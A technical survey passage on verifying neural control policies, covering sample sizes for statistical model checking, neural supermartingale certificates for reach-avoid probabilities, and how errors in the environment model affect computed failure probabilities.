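For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. Halving the error quadruples the number.

An error of 0.01 is of no use for a failure rate of one in a million. A designer can instead count how many runs succeed without a single failure. If the true rate were *p*, then *n* runs would all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out rates of one in a million or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05 for *p* = 10⁻⁶:

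$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\;\approx\;3{,}000{,}000.$$

If a run has 100 steps and each step takes 3 milliseconds, about three million runs take about ten days on one processor. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Error of at most 0.05 | 738 |
| Error of at most 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Error of at most 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
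| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with no failures seen | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000, with no failures seen | about 3 million |
| Failure rate near 1 in 1,000,000, measured to within a tenth of its value | about 384 million |

Exact computation has a clear advantage in the last row, since COOL-MC computed a probability of this size in less than a minute in the bridge study.

Many published tests use far fewer runs. *ROVER* (2025) tests a Mario Kart driving policy on 100 runs in one fixed environment. Hoeffding's formula gives an error of up to 0.14 for this sample size. Even if a policy never broke a rule in 100 runs, its true violation rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence.

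### Stopping early

Hoeffding's formula assumes the worst case, but fewer runs are enough when nearly all of them have the same outcome, because the estimate then has less random error. Under the normal approximation, estimating the probability to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 runs if half of them fail and about 3,500 if a tenth fail. In the Racetrack experiments, barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always arrived, so both needed far fewer runs than half-trained networks.

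Some rules exploit this by checking the results as they arrive. When the only question is whether the failure rate meets a limit, the classic choice is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose that a rate of 0.5% is acceptable and 1.5% is not. After *n* runs with *m* failures, the test computes how much more likely this result is under the acceptable rate:

$$\Lambda=\frac{0.005^m\cdot 0.995^{\,n-m}}{0.015^m\cdot 0.985^{\,n-m}}.$$

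To keep the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a policy at about 5% each, the test accepts the policy once Λ reaches 19 and rejects it once Λ falls to 1/19. If no run fails, it accepts after 292 runs. Each failure delays acceptance by about 109 runs, and if the first three runs all fail, the test rejects the policy. The error limits do not apply to failure rates between 0.5% and 1.5%, where the test may accept or reject the policy.

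Some stopping rules can badly underestimate a small failure probability. The Chow–Robbins method, for example, keeps sampling until a normal confidence interval, calculated from the observed variation, is narrow enough. If no run has failed yet, the observed variation is zero, so the interval has zero width. Suppose a policy fails once in 2,000 runs on average and the program first checks the interval after 1,000 runs. There is a 61% chance that none of those runs failed, in which case the program stops and reports a failure probability of zero.

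Gros and colleagues include this method in PyDSMC because it is common and needs few runs, but they warn that its intervals may contain the true value much less often than the stated 95%. In their grid experiment, the collision probability counted as settled after 1,000 runs. If none of those runs had a collision, a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, would still extend to 0.37%. Gros and colleagues recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses. PyDSMC offers Clopper–Pearson and others, but the user has to request them because the default is a standard method without a guarantee.

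An engineer can also invalidate a sound test by repeating it until the policy passes. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run has a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. If the engineer starts again after every failed attempt, the policy has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### The failure rate and the confidence level

"A failure rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The failure rate describes how the policy behaves in an environment with random events, such as slippery roads. The 95% confidence level means that if the same test procedure were used on many policies, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true failure rate. Any one interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the 95% is not the probability that a particular policy is safe. Calculating that probability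 would also require an assumption about how common safe policies were before the test.

Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, but reducing the chance of a wrong interval from 5% to one in a million takes only four times as many.

Requiring many estimates to be correct at once increases the number of runs only moderately. In a map with 500 starting cells and a separate 95% interval for each, up to 25 intervals could be wrong on average. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells gives at least 95% confidence that all 500 intervals are correct. Under Hoeffding's formula, this takes 49,518 runs per cell instead of 18,445.

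D'Argenio and colleagues use this division of the error to compare policies on several objectives, such as a satellite's usefulness and the risk of draining its battery. They represent a policy as a 32-bit number. A hash function combines this number with the current state to choose an action, so even a policy for an enormous model takes up almost no memory. Their program tries many random numbers, simulates each resulting policy, and computes a confidence interval for each objective. Combining the pessimistic ends of these intervals shows which trade-offs are achievable, up to the stated confidence. The method produced useful results on models too large for Storm. It cannot show in finite time that no better trade-off exists, because the program may have missed the best policy. Finding a sampled policy that clearly beats a trained network therefore proves that the network can be improved,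 but failing to find one doesn't show that the network is optimal.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures happen often. To correct for the change, it gives each failed run a weight equal to the run's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Successful runs get a weight of zero. The average weight over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability, provided that every failure possible in the original model remains possible in the altered one.

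Suppose a robot crashes only if its brake fails three times in a row, each time with probability 0.01. The crash probability is one in a million. If the simulation raises the chance of each brake failure to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash, and each crash has the weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The average weight over all runs, counting those without a crash as zero, is again one in a million. Estimating this probability to within 10% of its value takes about 2,700 runs, compared with 384 million at the original brake failure rate.

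The altered simulation can miss failures that the designer did not expect. Suppose the robot also crashes whenever a sensor fault occurs, which has a probability of one in 100,000 per run, and the altered simulation leaves this probability unchanged. The true crash rate is then about 11 in a million. But 2,700 runs have only a 2.7% chance of including a sensor fault, so nearly every experiment would give an estimate of about one in a million with a narrow confidence interval. Neural networks make such unexpected failures more likely because they can fail in situations that nobody thought to check.

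Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone. It divides the way to a failure into levels, such as shrinking distances to an obstacle. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the program saves the state and starts several new runs from there. The failure probability is the product of the chances of getting from one level to the next:

$$p=p_1\cdot p_2\cdots p_m.$$

With six levels and a chance of 0.1 at each, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 partial runs per level, or 120,000 in total, are enough to estimate it to within about 10% of its true value.

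Splitting requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, and levels that lead towards failure. If a network suddenly accelerates towards a distant obstacle, its distance from the obstacle does not predict the failure, and the extra runs start in the wrong places. Many runs may also descend from the same few saved states, which makes their results correlated. Gros and colleagues, whose training method also restarts runs from saved states, note that splitting requires knowledge of the state space.

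### Untested starting states and unfinished runs

Researchers who compute sound bounds object that simulation guarantees nothing about untested starting states. Choosing starting states at random gives a valid estimate only of the average failure rate. If the policy always crashes from one starting state in 10,000 and never from the others, the average is 0.01%, even though failure from that one state is certain.

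Supporters of simulation can argue that the average failure probability is the relevant figure when starting states in deployment follow the distribution used in the simulation, and that a map like Racetrack's shows where the risk is concentrated. They can also argue that simulation can cover longer runs, since MOSAIC's guarantee for the pendulum covers seven steps, while the Racetrack runs could last 10,000. But the Racetrack maps cover only cars that start at rest, so they do not show the risk for a car that enters the same cell at speed.

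The choice of starting states matters even more in tests of learned safety filters. A safety filter monitors another controller and overrides it when an action would be dangerous. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compare several ways of building such filters, including neural networks, for two simulated vehicles. They combine each filter with the same controller and measure safety and progress on the task. Their race car moves deterministically. If the controller is also deterministic, repeating a run from the same state adds no information, and the test can only estimate the share of starting states from which the car stays safe.

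Simulation also has to stop each run at some point, which is a problem for questions without a time limit. As in Crazy Climber, a tiny risk at every step makes a crash certain in the long run, but few crashes may occur within a step limit. For many applications, a limited horizon is appropriate because a flight or a shift ends. Otherwise, the report should include the share of undecided runs. If 2% of runs fail and 3% are still undecided at the limit, the estimate for unlimited time lies between 2% and 5%, plus sampling error.

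For finite models, methods such as the one in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) can handle unlimited time if the user knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If a run leaves a state 500 times, the probability that it never takes a given transition from that state is at most 0.7%. So once a run has circled among the same states for long enough, the program can conclude, with a stated confidence, that the run will never leave them. The program has to store visited states to detect this repetition, which gives up some of the memory advantage. The argument also fails for continuous states, because a run almost never returns to exactly the same state.

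## Proving a bound with a supermartingale certificate

A supermartingale certificate, unlike simulation, covers every starting state and runs of any length. It is a function *V* that assigns each state a number, roughly a danger level. The number is low in the starting states, high in the unsafe states, and falls on average at every step. A run that starts low rarely climbs to the high level, and the ratio of the two levels limits the probability that it does. A program can check that *V* falls by looking one step ahead from each state, without following whole runs.

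Earlier methods mostly searched for a polynomial *V*. They also required the environment and the policy to be polynomial, which excludes most neural networks. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues used a neural network as *V* instead. Their method applies to Lipschitz continuous systems, where a change in the state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

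### The conditions on *V*

Let the next state be *f*(*x*, π(*x*), ω), where *f* is the known environment, π the policy and ω random noise. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. To prove that this happens with probability at least *p*, Žikelić and colleagues look for a continuous function *V*, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, that satisfies four conditions:

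1. *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. *V*(*x*) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. *V*(*x*) ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, every state outside the goal with *V*(*x*) ≤ 1/(1 − *p*) satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\bigr]\;\le\;V(x)-\varepsilon.$$

For *p* = 0.99, the value in the unsafe states must be at least 100. The certificate takes its name from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random sequence whose next value is on average no higher than the current one.

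### Why success has probability at least *p*

Let λ = 1/(1 − *p*). We follow a run from a fixed starting state *x*₀ until the first step *T* at which it is in the goal or in a state with a value of at least λ.

A run stops with probability 1. Until *T*, the value falls by at least ε per step on average. It is at most 1 at the start and can't become negative, so the average number of steps before *T* is at most 1/ε.

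Now let *q* be the probability that a run stops outside the goal with a value of at least λ. These runs contribute at least *q*λ to the average value at *T*, and the others contribute at least 0. Since the value never rises on average before *T*,

$$q\lambda\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[V(x_T)]\;\le\;V(x_0)\;\le\;1,$$

and therefore *q* ≤ 1/λ = 1 − *p*. All other runs have reached the goal. Their values were below λ at every earlier step, so by condition 3 they never entered an unsafe state. The probability of success is therefore at least *p*.

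### A walk on the integers

Suppose a walk starts at 5 and at each step moves down by 1 with probability 0.8 or up by 1 with probability 0.2. It succeeds at 0 and fails at 10. Take *V*(*x*) = 2^(*x*−5). The value at the start is 1. A step down halves the value and a step up doubles it, so the average next value is

$$0.8\cdot\tfrac12 V(x)+0.2\cdot 2V(x)=0.8\,V(x).$$

The value falls by a fifth on average at each step. The smallest average fall is a fifth of 1/16, at *x* = 1, so ε = 1/80 works. The value at 10 is 2⁵ = 32, which proves that the walk fails with probability at most 1/32.

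| Function | Average next value | Value at 10 | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(*x*−5) | 0.80 *V*(*x*) | 32 | at most 1/32 (3.1%) |
| 3^(*x*−5) | 0.87 *V*(*x*) | 243 | at most 1/243 (0.41%) |
| Exact calculation | | | 1/1025 (0.098%) |

Both bounds are sound, but the first is 32 times the true value. The calculation would be just as short if the walk started at 500 and failed at 1,000, whereas computing the exact probability would require an equation for each of the 999 states between 0 and 1,000.

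For base 4, the average next value equals the current one, so condition 4 fails. This is acceptable if we only need to verify safety. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) requires only that *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in the unsafe states, and doesn't rise on average anywhere else. The value of *V* at the start is then an upper bound on the failure probability. The function 4^(*x*−10) meets these conditions and gives a bound of 1/1024. Storm's certificates for finite models use the same principle.

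A safety certificate exists even for a robot that never moves, but a reach-avoid supermartingale does not, because its value would have to keep falling forever without becoming negative.

### A learner and a verifier

For a neural policy, nobody can usually guess *V* by hand. Žikelić and colleagues find it with a loop of two programs, a learner that trains candidates and a verifier that tries to prove them valid:

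1. The learner trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
2. It trains a second network as *V*. The training loss measures how far *V* violates the conditions at a set of sample states. The output layer can't produce negative numbers, which takes care of condition 1.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the other conditions for all states, including those between the grid points.
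4. If every check succeeds, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the verifier adds the points where a check failed to the sample states, the grid becomes finer, and the learner trains again.
5. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

Conditions 2 and 3 are easier to check. The verifier uses interval arithmetic to pass a whole cell of states through the network, computing a guaranteed range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. This gives limits on *V* over the cell.

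Condition 4 is harder because it also involves the policy, the environment and the noise. The verifier checks a stricter condition at the grid points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\bigr]\;<\;V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\bigr).$$

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and *L*_V, *L*_f and *L*_π are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast *V*, the environment and the policy can change. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes the policy's action by at most *L*_π τ. The changes in state and action together change the next state by at most *L*_f(1 + *L*_π)τ, and the value of the next state by at most *L*_V times that. The value of the current state changes by at most *L*_V τ. These changes in value add up to at most τ*K*, so a fall of more than τ*K* at the grid point guarantees some fall at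 every state within τ of it.

If *L*_V is 10 and the other two constants are 1, then *K* is 30. With τ = 0.001, the value has to fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. The grid has about 9 million points for a square with sides of length 3, and about 91 billion for a cube with the same side length.

### Averaging over the noise

The average in condition 4 has no convenient formula when *V* is a neural network. The verifier therefore divides the possible noise values into pieces, multiplies the probability of each piece by an upper limit on *V* over that piece, and adds up the results. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, write this bound as

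$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{C}P(\omega\in C)\cdot\sup_{\omega\in C}V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega)).$$

Suppose the value of the next state is 2^ω, where ω has a triangular distribution on [−1, 1] with its peak at 0. The true expected value is 1.04. Dividing the range of ω into four equal pieces gives an upper bound of 1.24, and dividing it into eight gives 1.14. If the current value is 1.2, four pieces are too few to prove that the value decreases in expectation, but eight are enough if τ*K* is below 0.06. With two independent noise variables, using eight pieces for each gives 64 combinations at every grid point.

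The learner estimates the average from a few random noise values rather than computing a guaranteed bound, because an error in the estimate can only produce a bad candidate, which the verifier will reject.

### Changing the policy to fit the proof

Condition 4 contains the policy as well as *V*, so the learner can adjust both networks to make the value fall. Žikelić and colleagues tested how much this helps, using three policies with only a short initial training. When the policies were kept fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of them. When the learner could also change the policy, the loop certified a success probability of 96.7% for a simple linear system and 80.9% for an agent avoiding two obstacles, but it still found no certificate for a pendulum.

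The loop often produces a new policy together with its proof, whereas COOL-MC evaluates the policy an engineer already has. The new policy may earn less reward, because the loss in these experiments contains no reward term. An engineer who has to keep the original network can freeze it and train only *V*, but this was harder in the experiment, at least for weak policies.

The highest probabilities certified in 2022 were 93.3% for the linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for obstacle avoidance, all with better initial training and an adjustable policy. Each system had two state variables, and each run was limited to three hours. An older kind of certificate, which proves arrival first and then derives a safety bound, gave 83.4% for the linear system, 47.9% for the pendulum and no result for obstacle avoidance.

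The tasks were not very demanding. In the linear system, the starting states touch the edge of the goal, and the noise moves each variable by at most 0.01 per step, while the unsafe states are more than 1 unit away. The true failure probability is probably far below the certificate's upper bound of 6.7%.

### Logarithms for probabilities close to one

Proving a success probability of 99.9999% requires *V* to be at least a million in the unsafe states. If the nearest starting state is 1 unit from the unsafe states, *V* has to rise by 999,999 over that distance, so the constant *L*_V must be at least 999,999. The grid would then have to be impractically fine.

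Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of the certificate, *W* = ln *V*. It has to be at most 0 in the starting states and at least ln(1/(1 − *p*)) in the unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for 99.9999%. The last condition becomes

$$\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[e^{W(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))}\bigr]\;\le\;W(x)-\varepsilon.$$

In the walk on the integers, taking the natural logarithm turns 2^(*x*−5) into a straight line with a slope of 0.69. The average fall of *V* ranges from 0.0125 at 1 to 3.2 at 9, but on the logarithmic scale it is 0.22 everywhere, which suits a grid better. In one example with *p* = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic check works with cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, so a problem with two variables needs over 3,600 times fewer cells.

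They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual method multiplies one constant per layer, as if the worst case in every layer occurred at once. Suppose that increasing an input by 1 changes one hidden neuron by up to 4 and another by up to 1, and that the output gives these neurons weights of 1 and 2. The usual method multiplies the total change, 5, by the largest weight, 2, to get 10. Multiplying each change by its own weight gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. In the network this example comes from, a further refinement that uses the shape of the ReLU function lowers the constant to its exact value, 4.

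Badings and colleagues repeated the 2022 tasks and added a harder layout of the linear system. The table compares their method with their own version of the earlier method. It gives the highest probability for which at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes, and the average time.

| System (two state variables) | Earlier method | Logarithmic method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
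| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Obstacle avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

The highest level tried was 99.9999%. So the low probabilities certified before were largely due to the method's limits, although the learner could again change the policies. Simulation would need about three million runs without a failure to support the same claim, and only with 95% confidence.

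With three state variables, the method certified a bound of 99.9999% for one system in 454 seconds. For a robot moving in a plane, it certified 99.99% in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. With four variables, it certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. The method also worked for most policies from four other training algorithms, though no single choice of settings worked reliably on every task. Policies trained for longer tended to take slightly longer to certify.

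### Certificates in continuous time

A physical system also moves between the time steps of a discrete model. Suppose we replace the walk on the integers with a continuous motion that has the same average drift (−0.6) and variance (0.64) per unit of time. Its probability of reaching 10 before 0 is about 1 in 11,800, compared with 1 in 1,025 for the walk. A certificate for one model therefore doesn't prove a bound for the other.

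Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, introduced neural certificates for stochastic differential equations, d*X* = *f*(*X*) d*t* + *g*(*X*) d*W*, where *f* is the drift under the policy, *g* the strength of the noise and d*W* a random increment. The average change over one step gives way to the generator, the average rate at which *V* changes. For one variable it is

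$$\mathcal{G}V(x)=f(x)\,V'(x)+\tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x),$$

and it has to be negative outside the goal wherever *V* is below its unsafe level. For the continuous version of the walk and *V*(*x*) = 2^(*x*−5), the first term is −0.42 *V*(*x*) and the second is 0.15 *V*(*x*). The value falls on average at a rate of 26% per unit of time, so the bound of 1/32 holds here too.

The second derivative makes this check harder for a neural network. Neustroev and colleagues often found the interval bounds on the generator too loose to prove a decrease, so they split the affected cells until the proof succeeded or the splitting reached a set depth. They certified fixed policies for a pendulum and for a two-variable geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows with its state. The pendulum needed about 3 rounds of checking, averaging 15 seconds each, and the Brownian motion needed about 11, averaging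 21 seconds each.

The certificates also bound the probability that the system stays in the goal forever. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at a resting point inside the goal. The pendulum in the experiments has noise of constant strength, which eventually pushes it out of any bounded region, so only the reach-avoid part can apply.

### Making the training loss a proof

In these methods, the learner trains only on sample states, and a separate check has to cover the rest. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, combine training and checking for systems in continuous time. They divide the state space into cells and use interval arithmetic to compute limits on *V* and its generator in each cell. The loss adds up the worst violations that these limits allow. A loss of zero proves that no state in any cell violates a condition, so no separate check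 is needed. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions easily.

The table shows how the cost grew for geometric Brownian motion when Kong and colleagues certified a success probability of 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |

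In the same comparison, Neustroev and colleagues' method used about 93,000 cells for two variables and ran out of memory at three. Kong and colleagues' method handled up to five variables, but five took 27 times as long as four. Certificates avoid the errors that accumulate from step to step in an abstraction, but checking them still requires covering the whole state space.

Kong and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together. Their largest example was a model of the XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to pass from near-hovering to forward flight. The model has three state variables, and training took almost 23 hours. Every simulated run succeeded in this example and three others, but the certificates guaranteed a success probability of only 95%. Part of this gap arose because Kong and colleagues had asked for 95%, so the program did not search for a higher bound.

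For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues offer a less computationally demanding method that checks the conditions only at random states. With a million samples, it took about a minute and a half for ten variables. It showed with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the conditions hold in all but at most about 0.013% of the state space. This doesn't bound the failure probability, because the exceptional region might lie across the only route to the goal, where every run would pass through it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on success holds only if the conditions also hold in that region.

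### Value functions as candidates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already train a value function, which might serve as *V* and avoid a separate search. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can do so for properties that hold with probability 1, if the reward is suitable and the average time to reach the rewarded states is bounded.

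Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 in every step it spends in the goal and never leaves once it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 10 in the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9. Because of the discounting, this function decreases as the policy approaches the goal, as the certificate requires.

The experiments in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* used finite grid worlds, where the value function could be found by solving a system of equations. In a large environment, a trained value function is only approximate, and someone would still have to check the conditions in every state. The paper also covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it gives no certificate for a policy that succeeds with probability 0.99.

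*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses functions that bound the success probability from below. It derives them from an equation similar to the one for value functions, in a form suited to environments that a program can only sample. Without the environment's equations, however, a program can't check such a condition at every state, so it learns an estimate rather than a proven bound.

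### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a certificate is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. The network for *V* may be too small or badly trained, or the grid may be too coarse. Some kinds of certificate can't exist even for good policies. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines two functions. The first bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe region, even after the run has reached the goal. If the noise is normally distributed and the safe region is bounded, every run eventually leaves the region, so this certificate can't prove any positive probability of success, even though most runs may reach the goal first.

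Reach-avoid supermartingales don't have this problem, but they require a region that noise can't push the state out of. Normally distributed noise can push it out of any bounded region. The 2022 experiments avoided this by using bounded noise.

Other conditions leave no such gap in principle. Cao and colleagues discuss a function *v* that must be at least *p* in the starting states, at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in unsafe states, and that must not fall on average in a step from any state outside the goal and unsafe states. If runs can't continue forever without reaching the goal or leaving the safe region, such a function exists exactly when the success probability is at least *p*. When it is, the true success probability, as a function of the state, meets all these conditions. For the walk on the integers, this function equals exactly 1024/1025 at the start. The difficulty is finding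 a suitable function and proving that it is valid. The true probability is hard to represent because it meets the last condition with no margin for error.

The search for a certificate is more dependable for polynomial systems. Any weighted average of two functions that meet these conditions also meets them, so standard solvers can efficiently search polynomials up to a chosen degree. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) continues this line of work with certificates that can change over time. Neural networks can represent many more functions, but training may miss a valid certificate even if the network could represent one.

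To prove that a policy is unsafe, an engineer needs a second certificate, with the goal and the unsafe set swapped, that gives a lower bound on the failure probability. If the searches for both certificates fail, the engineer learns nothing about the policy, whereas simulating it for the same amount of time would have produced an estimate of the failure probability.

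## How errors in the environment model change the result

Every number computed so far describes how a policy behaves in a model, but the policy will run in an environment that may differ from that model. Critics conclude that a probability computed on a wrong model, however precise, describes the wrong system. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment Monitoring* that verification results are "only as good as the models themselves". Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch as an open problem in the field because most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated.

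Defenders of probabilistic model checking accept that environment models contain errors, but argue that a written model exposes its assumptions for others to check and can use ranges instead of single numbers. Testing a policy in a simulator also relies on a model, usually one that is harder to read. Critics and defenders disagree about how much damage an ordinary modelling error does and whether anyone would notice it in time.

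### How small errors add up

Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If a patient in the model moves to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3, and the true probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, the total variation is 0.01.

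To compare whole runs, we draw a run of the model and a run of the real system side by side. The two distributions over the next state share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so we can draw the two next states in a way that makes them equal with at least that probability. As long as both runs are in the same state, the policy behaves the same way in both, and the argument applies again at the next step. After *k* steps, the runs still agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^*k*. If they have agreed throughout, a collision has happened in both or in neither. For any event *A* within *k* steps, therefore,

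$$|P_{\text{model}}(A)-P_{\text{true}}(A)|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\;\le\;k\varepsilon.$$

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for finite and continuous state spaces and showed that it is tight. For example, if a model omits a fault that stops the robot with probability 0.001 at each step, it gives a probability of 0 for a breakdown within *k* steps. The true probability is 1 − 0.999^*k*, so the difference equals the bound.

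| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a time limit, the bound on the error is 1 for any positive ε. The actual error can also be 1, because a robot with the fault that the model omits is certain to break down eventually.

### Why the true error is often smaller, except for rare events

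The bound describes the worst case, where every error makes the event more likely and no later step can undo the effect. Many errors concern transitions that hardly affect the event, and others cancel out. A controller that keeps steering back to the same region also erases the effects of earlier deviations. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that its bounds for chains whose transitions can happen at any moment approach 1 exponentially fast as the time limit grows, while the actual difference usually stays much smaller.

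The walk on the integers from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be. Its failure probability is 1/1025, which rises to about 1/754 if the true probability of moving up is 0.21 instead of 0.2. The bound allows a difference of 0.39 within fifty steps, but the actual difference is 0.00035.

The relative error is large, however, because the true failure probability is 36% higher than the computed one. To fail, the walk must make five more upward moves than downward ones, so the error of about 6% in the odds of moving up compounds five times. Rare failures usually require several unlikely events, and the errors in their probabilities multiply.

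An error in the structure of the model can be much worse. In the earlier example, a robot crashes if its brake fails three times in a row. If the model treats the failures as independent, each with probability 0.01, the crash probability is one in a million. But if the first failure is a sign of worn pads, and each further failure then has a probability of one half, the crash probability is 1 in 400.

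The additive bound is of little use for very small probabilities. COOL-MC computed a probability of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ that the bridge policy uses up its budget. Over twenty yearly steps, ε would have to be below 6 × 10⁻⁸ just to keep the error bound smaller than that probability. A bound on relative errors works better. If every transition probability is correct to within 1%, the probability of each 100-step run is correct to within a factor between 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 2.7 (1.01¹⁰⁰), and so is the probability of any event made up of such runs. But this bound requires the model to assign a nonzero probability to every transition that can occur in the real environment.

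### Physics, rules, records and learned networks

Physics-based models tend to describe the main motion well but omit effects that nobody thought of. In *Case Study*, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train twelve small networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a corner using lidar. Their model combined the car's equations of motion with the geometry of laser rays hitting walls. For seven of the networks, a verification tool proved that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position in a 20-centimetre range. The check used no probabilities, so the proof corresponds to a failure probability of zero in the model. Ivanov and colleagues then tested each network in ten runs in a real hallway of the same dimensions.

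| Networks | Crashes with reflective surfaces covered | Crashes in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven proved safe in the model | 6 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

Shiny surfaces deflected some of the lidar's rays, so it registered open space where there was a wall. One of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Ivanov and colleagues took the low crash rate with covered surfaces as support for their lidar model, but the unverified networks did almost as well in that setting. They later reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, and the network that had always crashed was safe in only 24% of those runs.

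Hand-written rules often get the structure of a process wrong. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster et al., 2016) modelled a robot that hands an object to a person once its sensors confirm the person's gaze, grip and hand position. The model used a guessed accuracy of 95% for each sensor, and PRISM gave a success probability of 0.999995. The real robot succeeded in 88 of 100 trials with ten volunteers. Its controller was an ordinary program, but the same error could occur with a trained policy.

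Webster and colleagues first replaced the guessed sensor rates with measured ones, and PRISM again returned 0.999995. The model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly until it timed out, with a fresh chance of success each time. In the trials, a sensor that missed a person's grip usually kept missing it. The measured rates were also failures per handover, not per reading. When the model allowed only one reading per handover, the result fell to 0.900. Adding a 2% chance of dropping the object lowered it to 0.882, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 0.880. This figure matches the trials, but most of the rates came from the same trials, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

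Models built from clustered records, such as the sepsis model, treat all patients in a group as alike and have little data on unusual choices. If five patients in a group received a treatment and none died, the estimated risk of death is zero, but the data are consistent with a true risk of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The records also reflect doctors' decisions. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it will look more dangerous than it is.

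Learned networks can smooth over sudden changes. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, found this when they tried to repair the racing car's lidar model. When a ray is reflected, its measured distance jumps from a short value to the maximum, and a continuous network can represent the jump only by also producing every distance in between. They therefore trained a classifier on real scans to predict which rays get lost, and set those to the maximum range. They judged the result by comparing the car's steering on real and modelled scans, because a reflection predicted one ray too far to the side may make no difference to the car. They then proved that the car, with an added network that cleans up its scans, is safe under the modelled noise. They assumed in the proof that the noise model is correct, and left its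 remaining error to future work.

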